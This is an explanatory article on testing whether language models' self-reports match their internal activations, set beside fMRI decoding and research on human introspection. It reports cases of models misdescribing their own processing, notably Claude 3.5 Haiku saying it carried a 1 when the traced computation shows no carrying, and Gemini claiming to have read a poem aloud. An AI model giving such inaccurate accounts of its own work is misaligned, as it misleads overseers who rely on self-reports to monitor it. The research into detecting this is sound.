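# Checking what a language model says about its thinking against its internal activations

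## What is compared: a model's words and its activations

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. A user can ask such a model how it arrived at an answer, or what is going on inside it at the moment, and will nearly always get a fluent reply. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also record the numbers it computed along the way. This gives them two sources of evidence about the same computation, and they can check whether the two agree.

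Several ways of supervising AI systems already rely on self-reports, which here means anything a model writes about its own reasoning or internal state, during the task or afterwards. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) names three: reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, asking a model to criticise its own output, and asking how confident it is. All three assume that the model's words carry information about the computation behind them. Most of this research does not address the separate question of whether any experience accompanies the computation.

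### From text to activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*, which describes a teaching tool for this subject. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on the information at one token position. Both add their results to the vector that came in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as a sum, which in words (and without a rescaling step) is:

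new vector = old vector + attention output + perceptron output

After twenty layers, the vector at a token position equals the original token vector plus everything those layers added. This running sum, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. The broader term "activations" covers all the numbers the model computes at each layer and token while it processes a text. Unlike activations, the model's weights are set during training and stay the same from one text to the next.

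After the final layer, the model converts the last vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one token becomes the output. To write a second token, the model adds the first to its input and runs again. A model therefore runs many times to write a sentence about its own thinking, and the activations that produce that sentence are not the ones that produced the answer it describes. But attention gives later tokens access to what the model computed at earlier ones, so within a single conversation an earlier internal state can affect a later report. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model uses this access to report on its earlier states.

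### Features, probes and interventions

Researchers look for features in a model's activations because nobody can read raw activations and most single neurons respond to several unrelated things. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers have labelled with a concept. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". The sentence never mentions Texas, but while the model was processing it, a group of features became active that the researchers had labelled "Texas" because of the other texts that activate them. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, requiring that the pattern also affect behaviour related to the concept. They warn that a known direction may be only one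 of several ways the model encodes that concept.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from activations. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built one to tell happy from sad. They had a model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions, once when instructed to be happy and once when instructed to be sad. They averaged the residual stream over each answer, then took the difference between the happy and sad averages, with some rescaling. This difference is a direction, and the probe scores new text by how far its activations point in that direction.

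A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues list several ways a probe can mislead: it may have learned something that merely correlates with the property of interest, the information may be left over from an earlier step and unused in later ones, and a flexible enough probe can find a pattern in noise. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real labels. A probe that reached 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones would be weak evidence that the activations encode the property.

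Researchers can test whether a model uses the information in its activations by intervening, which means deliberately changing activations during processing and observing the effect. Lincroft and colleagues explain this with two sentences, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model continues with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome". The experimenter runs the first sentence, copies the activation at one layer and one token, and pastes it into the same place while the model processes the second. If the model now answers "Paris", the copied activation was enough to cause the change, but if it still answers "Rome", the information that matters was somewhere else. Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the Dallas sentence by suppressing the Texas features and switching on California features taken from a sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This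 is much better evidence for an intermediate Texas step than the presence of the features alone.

### Four kinds of self-report

The words on the other side of the comparison also come in different kinds, and they relate to the computation in different ways.

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. Each token goes back into the input, so the written reasoning can help produce the answer as well as describe how the model reached it. It can still leave out steps that took place only in the activations, or include steps that didn't affect the answer.

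An explanation that a model gives after answering cannot have contributed to the answer. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. In the last of six steps, the model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, adjusting words until it felt right. It had no means of doing so. Comșa and Shanahan interpret the passage as an imitation of what human writers report, since the training data must contain many such reports. This is usually called confabulation, a sincere-sounding explanation that does not come from the process it claims to describe.

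A model can also report on a current internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted a "thought" in Claude models' activations and asked whether they noticed it. The state is present while the model reports on it, so the model doesn't need to recover anything from an earlier task.

The last kind of report is a numerical rating, which is easy to correlate with a probe's score. Martorell and Bianchi asked models to rate how happy they were "right now" from 0 to 9. They tested eight open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, small by current commercial standards, in 100 conversations of ten turns each, with probes for happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness. When they read the probe over the reply just before the question, a rise of one standard deviation in its score went with a rise of only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the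 rating, depending on the concept. When they read it at the start of the answer, after the question, the figure was 0.09 to 0.33. The question had shifted the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with conversations that continued without it, and a question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as far. So the ratings mostly followed a state that the question had helped to create, while someone who asks a model how it is doing presumably wants to know about its state before the question.

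### Process, answer and report

In each of these cases, the internal process, the answer it produces, and the report about the process are separate things. An ordinary benchmark measures only the answer. A user who reads an explanation has both the answer and the report. Even if the reported process would lead to the answer, that is only weak evidence that it took place, because many different processes lead to the same answer.

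A model can also answer well but report poorly on how it chose its answers. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to choose between products on behalf of 100 characters. Each character had randomly drawn preferences over five attributes. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care about the noise of a washing machine and hardly at all about its price. The researchers compared the weights they had tried to instil, the weights they could recover from the model's choices, and the weights the model gave when asked, on a scale from −100 to 100. Early in training, the weights recovered from its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but the reported weights correlated with the recovered ones at only about 0.25. Later in the same training run, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the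 researchers had never trained the model on reports.

A report is faithful if it matches the process it describes. It is also grounded if that process caused it, so that the match is not a coincidence. Atkinson and colleagues draw the same distinction, but they check faithfulness against the model's choices, which they take as evidence of the process.

Suppose a model picks one of two hotels and correctly explains that it gave most weight to the guest ratings. Travellers generally do care about guest ratings, and the training data will be full of advice to consider them, so the model might well have given the same explanation if it had decided by the age of the building. In that case the report is faithful but not grounded, and it will be wrong as soon as the model decides in a less ordinary way. This is why the experiment with the characters used random preferences. Before any such training,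 every model that Atkinson and colleagues tried, except the smallest, already reported its weights better than chance. They suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports.

People can also describe their own thinking correctly from general knowledge, without observing it. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, imagine someone who has read in a popular psychology book that people judge how common a thing is by how easily examples come to mind. That person may correctly say "I am doing this now" without having noticed themselves doing it. Lindsey gives a simpler example: a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it learned the phrase in training and did not inspect its architecture. In some tests, a model can also be right by luck. If it names one of four plausible methods at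 random, it will be right a quarter of the time.

A report that matches the model's process is therefore weak evidence on its own. The better test is to change the process and see whether the report changes with it. If the experimenter makes the model choose hotels by noise level, a report grounded in that process will start to mention noise, while a stock explanation will still mention guest ratings.

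In the opposite failure, a model's rating depends on its activations but poorly describes the state it was asked about. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept, so the activations did influence the ratings. But the rating tracked the probe for its own concept more closely than the other probes in only 9 of the 32.

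Comșa and Shanahan found that a model could sometimes estimate its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, from the text it had just written. They count this as a minimal form of introspection, but anyone else could have read the same text. Some researchers therefore require more than a causal link. Lindsey requires the causal path to stay inside the model. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, require privileged access, meaning that a model can get information about itself more easily than an outside observer can.

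### Inferred and imposed references

All these tests need independent evidence of what happened inside the model. Without it, as Ferrara points out, a true report and one that merely sounds true get the same score.

Researchers can infer the reference from the activations, for example by using a probe or by tracing a circuit, which is a partial map of which features influenced which on the way to an answer. Such references can describe what a model does when nobody interferes, which is usually what people want to know, but they can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues draw their maps, called attribution graphs, using a substitute model that only approximates the original. They treat the maps as hypotheses, and they got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If a report disagrees with an inferred reference, either may be wrong. Martorell and Bianchi faced this problem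 because bad probes would also produce weak correlations. Among other evidence for their probes, they showed that pushing the activations along each probe's direction changed the tone of a model's replies in a way that a second model could recognise.

The alternative is for the experimenter to impose the reference by making an intervention and then asking the model about it. Ferrara argues that the experimenter then knows what changed, where, and how strongly, without having to work it out from the activations. The input text also stays the same, so the model cannot find the answer there, as *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) notes of its own design. Comparing runs with and without the intervention bears directly on grounding, because it shows whether the report changes when the internal state does. According to Ferrara, psychologists cannot set a particular internal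 representation in a person and then ask about it.

An imposed reference is firmer for these reasons, but mostly about whether and where the activations were changed. What the change represents in the model is less certain, since someone had to choose the pattern and label it. An intervention can also produce a correct report without acting through the state being reported, a problem Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing. For example, training that makes a model take more risks might separately teach it to call itself risk-seeking, so its self-description would be correct without depending on its tendency to take risks. Lindsey adds that planted activations put a model in a situation it never encounters in training or ordinary use. A model that can detect them may still be unable to explain how it solved a problem, and to check those explanations researchers mostly have to rely on inferred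 references.

This work is most often compared to scanning a person's brain while they say what they are thinking about. The model's self-report corresponds to what the person says, and its activations correspond to the scan.

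## How human thoughts are matched to brain scans

Most studies that match human thoughts to brain activity use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). A volunteer lies in a scanner and does something the experimenter has chosen, such as listening to a story or imagining a game of tennis, while the machine scans the whole brain every two or three seconds. The images come without labels, so researchers learn which activity goes with which thought by pairing the images with the instruction they gave, the story or film they played, or the volunteer's own account.

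### What the scanner measures

The scanner detects a change in the blood's oxygen level. When neurons in one part of the brain become more active, more blood flows there, and the oxygen supply rises by more than the tissue's oxygen use, as *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* explains. The share of haemoglobin without oxygen therefore falls. Haemoglobin with and without oxygen has different magnetic properties, so the scanner's signal, called the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal, rises.

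According to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*, a review of the method's medical uses, the BOLD signal peaks about four to five seconds after a stimulus and takes roughly another ten to settle. Neurons fire within milliseconds, but the signal is so slow that the responses to two thoughts a second apart overlap. For speech, *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model*, in Scientific American, estimates that one image captures the response to as many as 20 words.

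It is also coarse. The scanner divides the brain into blocks called voxels, usually several millimetres across, and gives one number for each. A voxel that size contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. If half of them became more active and the other half less, the number might hardly change.

It is also hard to say what "active" means in a brain scan. A 2026 review, *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, reports that BOLD follows the signals arriving in a region and the processing within it more closely than the spikes its neurons send onwards. Sometimes BOLD doesn't follow energy use either. *Task-evoked deactivations* (2026) compared BOLD with glucose consumption during a card-sorting task and found that consumption rose in some regions where BOLD stayed level or fell. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen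 metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar mismatch with oxygen use.

### How a region comes to count as "activated"

The whole brain is active all the time, so researchers compare conditions. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* describes the usual logic as subtracting a control condition, which leaves out the mental process of interest, from a target condition that includes it. For example, a volunteer might alternate every half minute between reading words and looking at meaningless strings of letters.

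Software then uses the timing of the two conditions to calculate how the BOLD signal would rise and fall in a voxel that responded only to words. It compares this predicted curve with the recording from every voxel. If a voxel's recording is similar enough to the curve to pass a statistical test, researchers call the voxel activated and colour it in on the map.

The map's label comes from the experimenter's description of the tasks. If words are more interesting than letter strings as well as more meaningful, some of the coloured voxels may respond to interest rather than to meaning, and the image does not show which ones.

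Testing many voxels at once can also produce false positives. In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues demonstrated this by scanning a dead Atlantic salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Following the protocol for human volunteers, they asked it what emotion the people were feeling. They then tested 8,064 voxels at a threshold that noise passes one time in a thousand, so about eight should have passed by chance. Sixteen passed, including some in a cluster inside the salmon's brain. Two standard corrections for the number of tests eliminated all sixteen. Published human studies at the time commonly used the same uncorrected threshold.

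Correcting for the number of tests doesn't prevent circular analysis, which means choosing voxels because they show an effect and then using the same data to measure its size. Suppose researchers scan 20 people and look for voxels whose activity correlates with a questionnaire score. If the data are pure noise and there are 10,000 voxels, about 100 will show a positive or negative correlation stronger than 0.56. Reporting the average strength of those 100 would make noise look like a strong effect. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the voxels with one part of the data and measuring the effect in another. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, checked 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 42% of them. Readers could not trust the effect sizes reported from those analyses,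 although a real effect can survive a circular analysis.

### Reverse inference

A contrast supports the claim that a brain region becomes more active when people do a particular thing. Researchers often want to infer the reverse, using activity in a region to work out what a person is thinking or feeling. In one experiment, volunteers could punish someone who had cheated them in an economic game, and the striatum, a region deep in the brain, became active when they did. The researchers concluded that punishing cheats is rewarding, because earlier studies had found activity in the striatum during rewards.

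Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, called this step reverse inference. It is not logically valid, because the striatum may also become active for other reasons, but it can still provide evidence. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

P(process | activation) = P(activation | process) × P(process) / [P(activation | process) × P(process) + P(activation | no process) × P(no process)]

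P(process) is the prior, the probability, before anyone looks at the scan, that the process was taking place. The vertical bar means "given". The result depends on the prior and on how much more often the region is active when the process is taking place than when it isn't.

Poldrack examined the claim that activity in Broca's area, on the left side of the frontal lobe, means a person is using language. He took a 20-millimetre cube in that area and searched BrainMap, a database of published imaging results, which then held 3,222 comparisons between conditions.

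| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in the cube | 166 | 199 |
| No activity in the cube | 703 | 2,154 |

The cube was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 19.1%, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5%. With a prior of 0.5, the formula gives:

(0.191 × 0.5) / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69

The scan raises the probability that language was involved from 50% to 69%. The ratio of the two rates, the Bayes factor, is 2.3, and by the convention Poldrack cites, anything below 3 is weak evidence. The prior of 0.5 was also generous for a process that the task did not directly involve. Only 27% of the comparisons in BrainMap concerned language, and using that as the prior gives a probability of 45%, so when this part of Broca's area was active, the study was more likely to be about something other than language.

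A smaller region can be more selective. The Bayes factor was 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube at the same place and 1.7 for a 40-millimetre cube. All these figures depend on what researchers had chosen to study and on how BrainMap sorted their studies. Poldrack considered BrainMap's categories, such as "language", too coarse for precise inferences about mental processes.

### Yes or no by imagining tennis

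Experimenters can make a reverse inference much more reliable by limiting what the person might be doing. Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues did this in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* (2010), a study of 54 patients with severe brain injuries in a vegetative or minimally conscious state. They asked each patient to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds, then rest, and in other scans to imagine walking through a familiar city or their own home. In healthy people, these two kinds of imagery activate clearly different parts of the brain. Five of the patients produced the expected patterns.

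The researchers then tried to communicate with one of the five, a man who could not answer questions at the bedside. They told him to imagine tennis for one answer and walking for the other, and asked six questions about his family and his past, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. For five questions, the pattern of brain activity matched the correct answer. For the sixth, they found too little activity to interpret.

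The cue to respond was the same word whichever answer was right, so hearing the word "tennis" could not have produced the result. The researchers only had to choose between two patterns they had already recorded from this patient, so they did not need to know everything else that can activate those regions. They learned his answer to each question, but not what else he was thinking.

A missing pattern is much harder to interpret than a detected one. *Functional MRI Motor Imagery Tasks to Detect Command Following* reports that scans detected imagined tennis playing in nine of ten healthy volunteers, but in none of three patients who followed commands at the bedside.

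### Decoders trained on one person

A decoder is a program that estimates what a person heard, saw or imagined from their brain activity. Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) described the best-known fMRI decoder for language in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*. They scanned three people listening to 16 hours of podcasts and radio stories, and built a model for each person that predicts the brain's response to a given sequence of words.

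Decoding uses this model to turn scans into text by trial and error. GPT-1, an early language model from OpenAI, generates likely continuations of the text so far. The person's own model predicts the brain activity each continuation would produce, and the program keeps the continuations whose predicted activity is closest to the actual scan. It then moves on to the next words. The method works despite the slowness of BOLD because it compares whole candidate sequences with the scan, so it doesn't have to read individual words from an image.

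Scientific American reports that, on stories it had not seen in training, the decoder captured meaning better than chance at 72 to 82% of time points. Text can beat chance without matching the meaning closely. According to UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds*, the text closely matched the intended meaning about half the time. When a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet", which keeps the gist but changes "I" to "she". The decoder often made mistakes with pronouns. The researchers picked the published examples by hand to show typical behaviour. GPT-1 would have made the text fluent even if the scan had contributed little, so only the text's match with the story counts as evidence that the decoder picked up meaning from the scan.

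NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) describes how participants also imagined telling one of five short stories, and the researchers could identify the story from the decoder's output. Decoding failed when participants named animals or told themselves a different story while listening, and when the researchers applied one person's decoder to another. Brains do not line up voxel by voxel, as an expert told the Science Media Centre, so a decoder needs hours of recordings from the person who will use it. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) used 13.5 hours of data from each of eight participants and found that recording more from each person helps decoding more than recruiting more people.

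In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) decoded what six volunteers saw as they watched short videos. Other people had written 20 captions for each video. A language model turned the captions into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and Horikawa trained a simple linear model for each volunteer to predict those numbers from brain activity. To describe a new video, a program started with a meaningless placeholder and changed and added words over 100 rounds, keeping the versions whose numbers were closest to those predicted from the volunteer's brain activity. When one volunteer watched someone jump from the top of a waterfall, the text went from "spring flow" to a full sentence about a person jumping over a waterfall on a mountain ridge, according to Scientific American's *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity—And Writes Captions for It*.

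The finished descriptions identified the right video out of 100 about half the time, compared with 1% for guessing. When volunteers recalled the videos instead of watching them, accuracy reached nearly 40% for the best of them. A description passes this test if it resembles the right video's captions more than those of the other 99, so it can still contain many errors. Descriptions with their words shuffled still did fairly well, so much of the success came from having the right words in any order. But accuracy was higher with the original word order, and Horikawa took this as evidence that the brain activity also carried information about who was doing what to whom. He could not rule out that the method favours ordinary scenes, since he had no videos of unusual events, such as a man biting a dog.

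Horikawa calls the decoder's text a translation through a particular framework and warns against treating it as a pure readout of the brain. For example, he had told the people who wrote the training captions to describe what was visible and leave out emotional reactions, so the decoder rarely produced anything about emotions, whatever the volunteers felt. He suggests training on the volunteers' own reports instead. He would also need their reports as the reference for mind wandering and dreams, where there is no video or instruction to check against.

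### How far people can report on their own minds

Psychologists have argued for decades about how far to trust people's reports of their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described an experiment in which shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12% chose the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, they talked about the stockings and never mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

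Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with general theories about why people act, without observing the cause in their own case. Comparing participants with outsiders supports this better than the errors alone. In another of the experiments they describe, participants judged a job applicant and then said how much details such as a spilled cup of coffee had influenced them. Outsiders who only imagined reading about the applicant gave almost the same answers. Participants were mostly wrong about what had influenced their judgements. They were accurate only about their judgement of the applicant's intelligence, and the outsiders were accurate about that too. The participants therefore showed no privileged access, in the sense used for language models.

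Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, got people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the researchers handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the trials, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 13% of these trials, and in at most about a quarter when the researchers counted every later sign of suspicion. In the rest, participants explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. Some mentioned features that only that face had, such as earrings.

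These explanations cannot describe the original decision, so they are confabulations. They were about as detailed, emotional and certain as the explanations for real choices, so a listener could not have told which were false by how they sounded. This does not show that people also invented their reasons when they had the right photograph.

Ericsson and Simon replied to the sceptics in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), arguing that the reliability of a report depends on what the experimenter asks for and when. People can report information while they are attending to it. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 can say each intermediate result aloud, and a researcher can compare the sequence with the time taken and the errors made. But the shoppers who were asked why they preferred a pair of stockings had probably never attended to the effect of its position, so they had nothing to remember and could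 only infer an answer.

Nisbett and Wilson disagree with Ericsson and Simon less than the titles of their work suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about what they are attending to or feeling, and criticized reports about causes. Ericsson and Simon accepted that people answer many "why" questions by guessing. Later evidence supports the distinction between asking people to think aloud and asking them to explain their thinking. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants and found that thinking aloud had practically no effect on task performance, while asking people to explain their thinking did change it. But even when reporting doesn't affect performance, a careful report will omit steps that the person takes without attending to them.

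### Inner speech on request and inner speech that happens by itself

Even when an instruction to think something works, the resulting thought may differ from the same kind of thought arising on its own. Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues (2016) tested this for inner speech, or saying words silently to oneself, in *Exploring the Ecological Validity of Thinking on Demand*. Five volunteers first lay in the scanner and silently repeated words supplied by the researchers. They then spent four days learning to describe their experience with a method Hurlburt had developed, in which a beeper goes off at random and the person notes what was in their mind just before the beep. Interviewers went over the notes with them and tried to separate what they had experienced from what they assumed they must have experienced.

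The volunteers then returned for nine 25-minute scanning sessions with no task. The beeper sounded four times per session, which gave 36 moments per person, and the researchers used the volunteers' descriptions to find the ones that contained inner speech. They compared brain activity at those moments with activity during the earlier task in Heschl's gyrus, which is part of the brain's hearing system, and the left inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area.

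When the volunteers repeated words on request, activity fell in Heschl's gyrus and rose in the left inferior frontal gyrus. When inner speech occurred spontaneously, activity rose in Heschl's gyrus and did not change significantly in the left inferior frontal gyrus. A researcher who had mapped inner speech with the repetition task and then looked for the same pattern in a resting volunteer would have missed the spontaneous inner speech.

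The result comes from only five people. Repeating a supplied word differs from ordinary inner speech both because it is done on request and because the volunteer doesn't choose the word. The result also depends on the volunteers having described their experiences correctly, because the researchers had no other way to know which scans to count as inner speech.

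## How Claude added 36 and 59, and how it said it did

The inner-speech study had to rely on its volunteers' descriptions, but researchers at Anthropic could check a model's description against its computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024, how it had added 36 and 59. Its answer was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers had traced the computation that led to 95 and found a different method, with no sign of carrying.

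Lindsey and colleagues published the exchange in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from largely the same team, describes the tracing method and most of the experiments on the sum.

### How an attribution graph is made

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and how strongly, as the model produced one output token. To get features that people can label, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder as a substitute for the model's multilayer perceptrons. The one for Haiku has 30 million features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the perceptron outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training pushed the transcoder to reproduce the perceptrons' outputs while keeping few features active, about 235 per token on average.

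The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of its perceptrons. Haiku's transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The team also built a replacement for a smaller research model, with an error of about 11.5%. This replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of prompts that left out the easiest cases.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement model. At each layer and token, they calculate the difference between the transcoder's output and the original's, and add it back as an "error node". Nobody can interpret an error node, and it has no inputs in the graph, so its contribution remains unexplained. The researchers also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and hold them fixed. The replacement then gives exactly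 the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may still use a different mechanism.

Holding the attention patterns and a rescaling step fixed also makes the direct effect of one feature on another easy to calculate:

effect of feature A on feature B = activation of A × weight from A to B

B's total input is the sum of these effects, including those from the prompt's tokens and the error nodes. The researchers can therefore divide this input exactly among its sources and work back from the output to the prompt.

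The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so a program prunes it, keeping the nodes that most influence the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, and the pruned graph explains about a fifth less of the model's behaviour. Researchers then group features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand. The published diagrams show these groups, so they depend on human judgement about which features belong together and what to call them.

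The graph describes the replacement model, and Lindsey and colleagues test it by intervening on the original model. They typically set a supernode's features to the negative of their normal values and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They give most weight to changes in the output, because their way of intervening guarantees some of the predicted changes in other features.

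### From 36 and 59 to 95

In arithmetic, researchers can check a feature's label against every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears as a regular grid of points. The researchers had earlier mistaken a "6 plus 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5, because they had seen it only on ordinary text.

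On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", one path in the graph estimates the size of the total. Features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates features for a sum near 92. Another path determines the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate the "6 plus 9" features, which activate features for a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The diagram in *Circuit Tracing* also shows a third path, with precision between these two.

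The "6 plus 9" features work like entries in a memorised addition table. The model needs them because a feature adds up its inputs and becomes active above a threshold. Suppose a single feature took the two digits directly and had to respond to every sum of 5. Its total input for two digits is a contribution from the first plus a contribution from the second, so:

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

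If 1+4 and 2+3 both exceed the threshold, then 1+3 or 2+4 must exceed it too, so the feature also responds to a wrong sum. An intermediate step that detects particular pairs avoids this.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by suppressing features in the original model:

| Features suppressed | Effect |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | The answer becomes 98; the estimate near 92 stays mostly intact |
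| Second number ends in 9 | The answer becomes 91 |
| "6 plus 9" | The output spreads over a range of about 5 |
| Rough size of either number | The estimate weakens; the last-digit path is unaffected |

The model would answer 98 if it added 9 and 9 in the ones place, but by the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

The answer 98 does not rule out carrying either, because 9 plus 9 also carries a 1. The stronger evidence against carrying is that the estimate persisted when the researchers disrupted the last-digit path, since the tens digit in the school method depends on the ones column. A more direct test would replace the "6 plus 9" features with "2 plus 3" features. Both sums end in 5, but 2 plus 3 carries nothing, so the school method would now give 85, while the method in the graph would still give 95.

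The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in text that contains no addition problem, which supports its label. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995. When they replaced "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

### The model's explanation

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the sum in a chat, requesting a one-word answer, and then asked for a brief explanation of how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added 3, 5 and 1 to get the 9 in the tens place. The researchers recomputed the graph for this longer prompt, tracing back from 95, and found the same input, lookup and sum features. So the change of prompt does not explain the mismatch between the model's explanation and the graph.

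The explanation is partly right. The model did combine the 6 and the 9, although the graph shows this producing a final digit of 5, not the number 15. The carrying and the separate sum of the tens don't appear in the graph, and the explanation leaves out the estimate.

The model had to answer in one word, so it could not write down a carry before giving the total. If it had written out its working, it could have used the written 1 when calculating the tens digit, and "carried the 1" might have been an accurate description.

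Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data. It learned to add through training that adjusted its weights to make correct answers more likely, whatever internal method produced them, and that did not require the method to match the explanations.

This is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. The graph starts from the token 95, so it shows how the model added but not what produced the words "carried the 1". Researchers could alter how the model adds, for instance by suppressing the size estimate, and see whether the explanation changes. Atkinson and colleagues propose another test, which looks for computational structure shared by a decision and the report about it. Here, it would check whether the features that produced 95 also contributed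 to the explanation.

A model's reports can match its computation even when it learns the two separately. In Atkinson and colleagues' experiment with invented characters, the model's reports improved without any training on reports. Preferences may be easier to report than addition because people often put them into words, while few texts describe adding by combining a rough total with a last digit. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether training on explanations can make a model's reports match its computation.

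The reply may also have been a justification of the answer rather than a claim about mechanism. A teacher who asks "how did you get that?" usually wants to see why the answer is right, and the model's reply correctly shows that. But the reply is in the first person and the past tense, so a user who wanted to know what the model had done would take it as an account of that. One question can't distinguish the two, but researchers could ask separately for a proof and for the method used, or describe both methods and ask the model to say which it used. If it still chose carrying after being told clearly that the question was about its internal processing, the reply would be hard to defend as a justification.

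In its public summary of the research, Anthropic points out that people don't know exactly how their own brains work either. People also give standard reasons for choices that had other causes, as the shoppers with the stockings did. But the method shown in the graph is simple enough to state in a sentence, so the model's explanation did more than leave out fine detail.

The exchange shows that a model can add correctly and then describe a method for which there is no evidence in its activations. It doesn't show how often this happens, because it includes only one explanation of one sum. The evidence for how the model actually adds is broader, since Ameisen and colleagues found the same kinds of features, connected in similar ways, across the 10,000 sums.

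### How much the graph can leave out

Lindsey and colleagues succeeded on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published cases from those. They call these cases existence proofs, and say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Addition is an unusually favourable case because researchers can check each feature on every two-digit sum.

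Some of the failures come from holding the attention patterns fixed. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(b)". The graph did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, because that happened in the attention patterns. In another case, the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why it had refused.

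Carrying could be hidden in the same places, or among the nodes that pruning removed. The graph and the interventions are therefore stronger evidence that the model used an estimate and a last digit than that it did no carrying.

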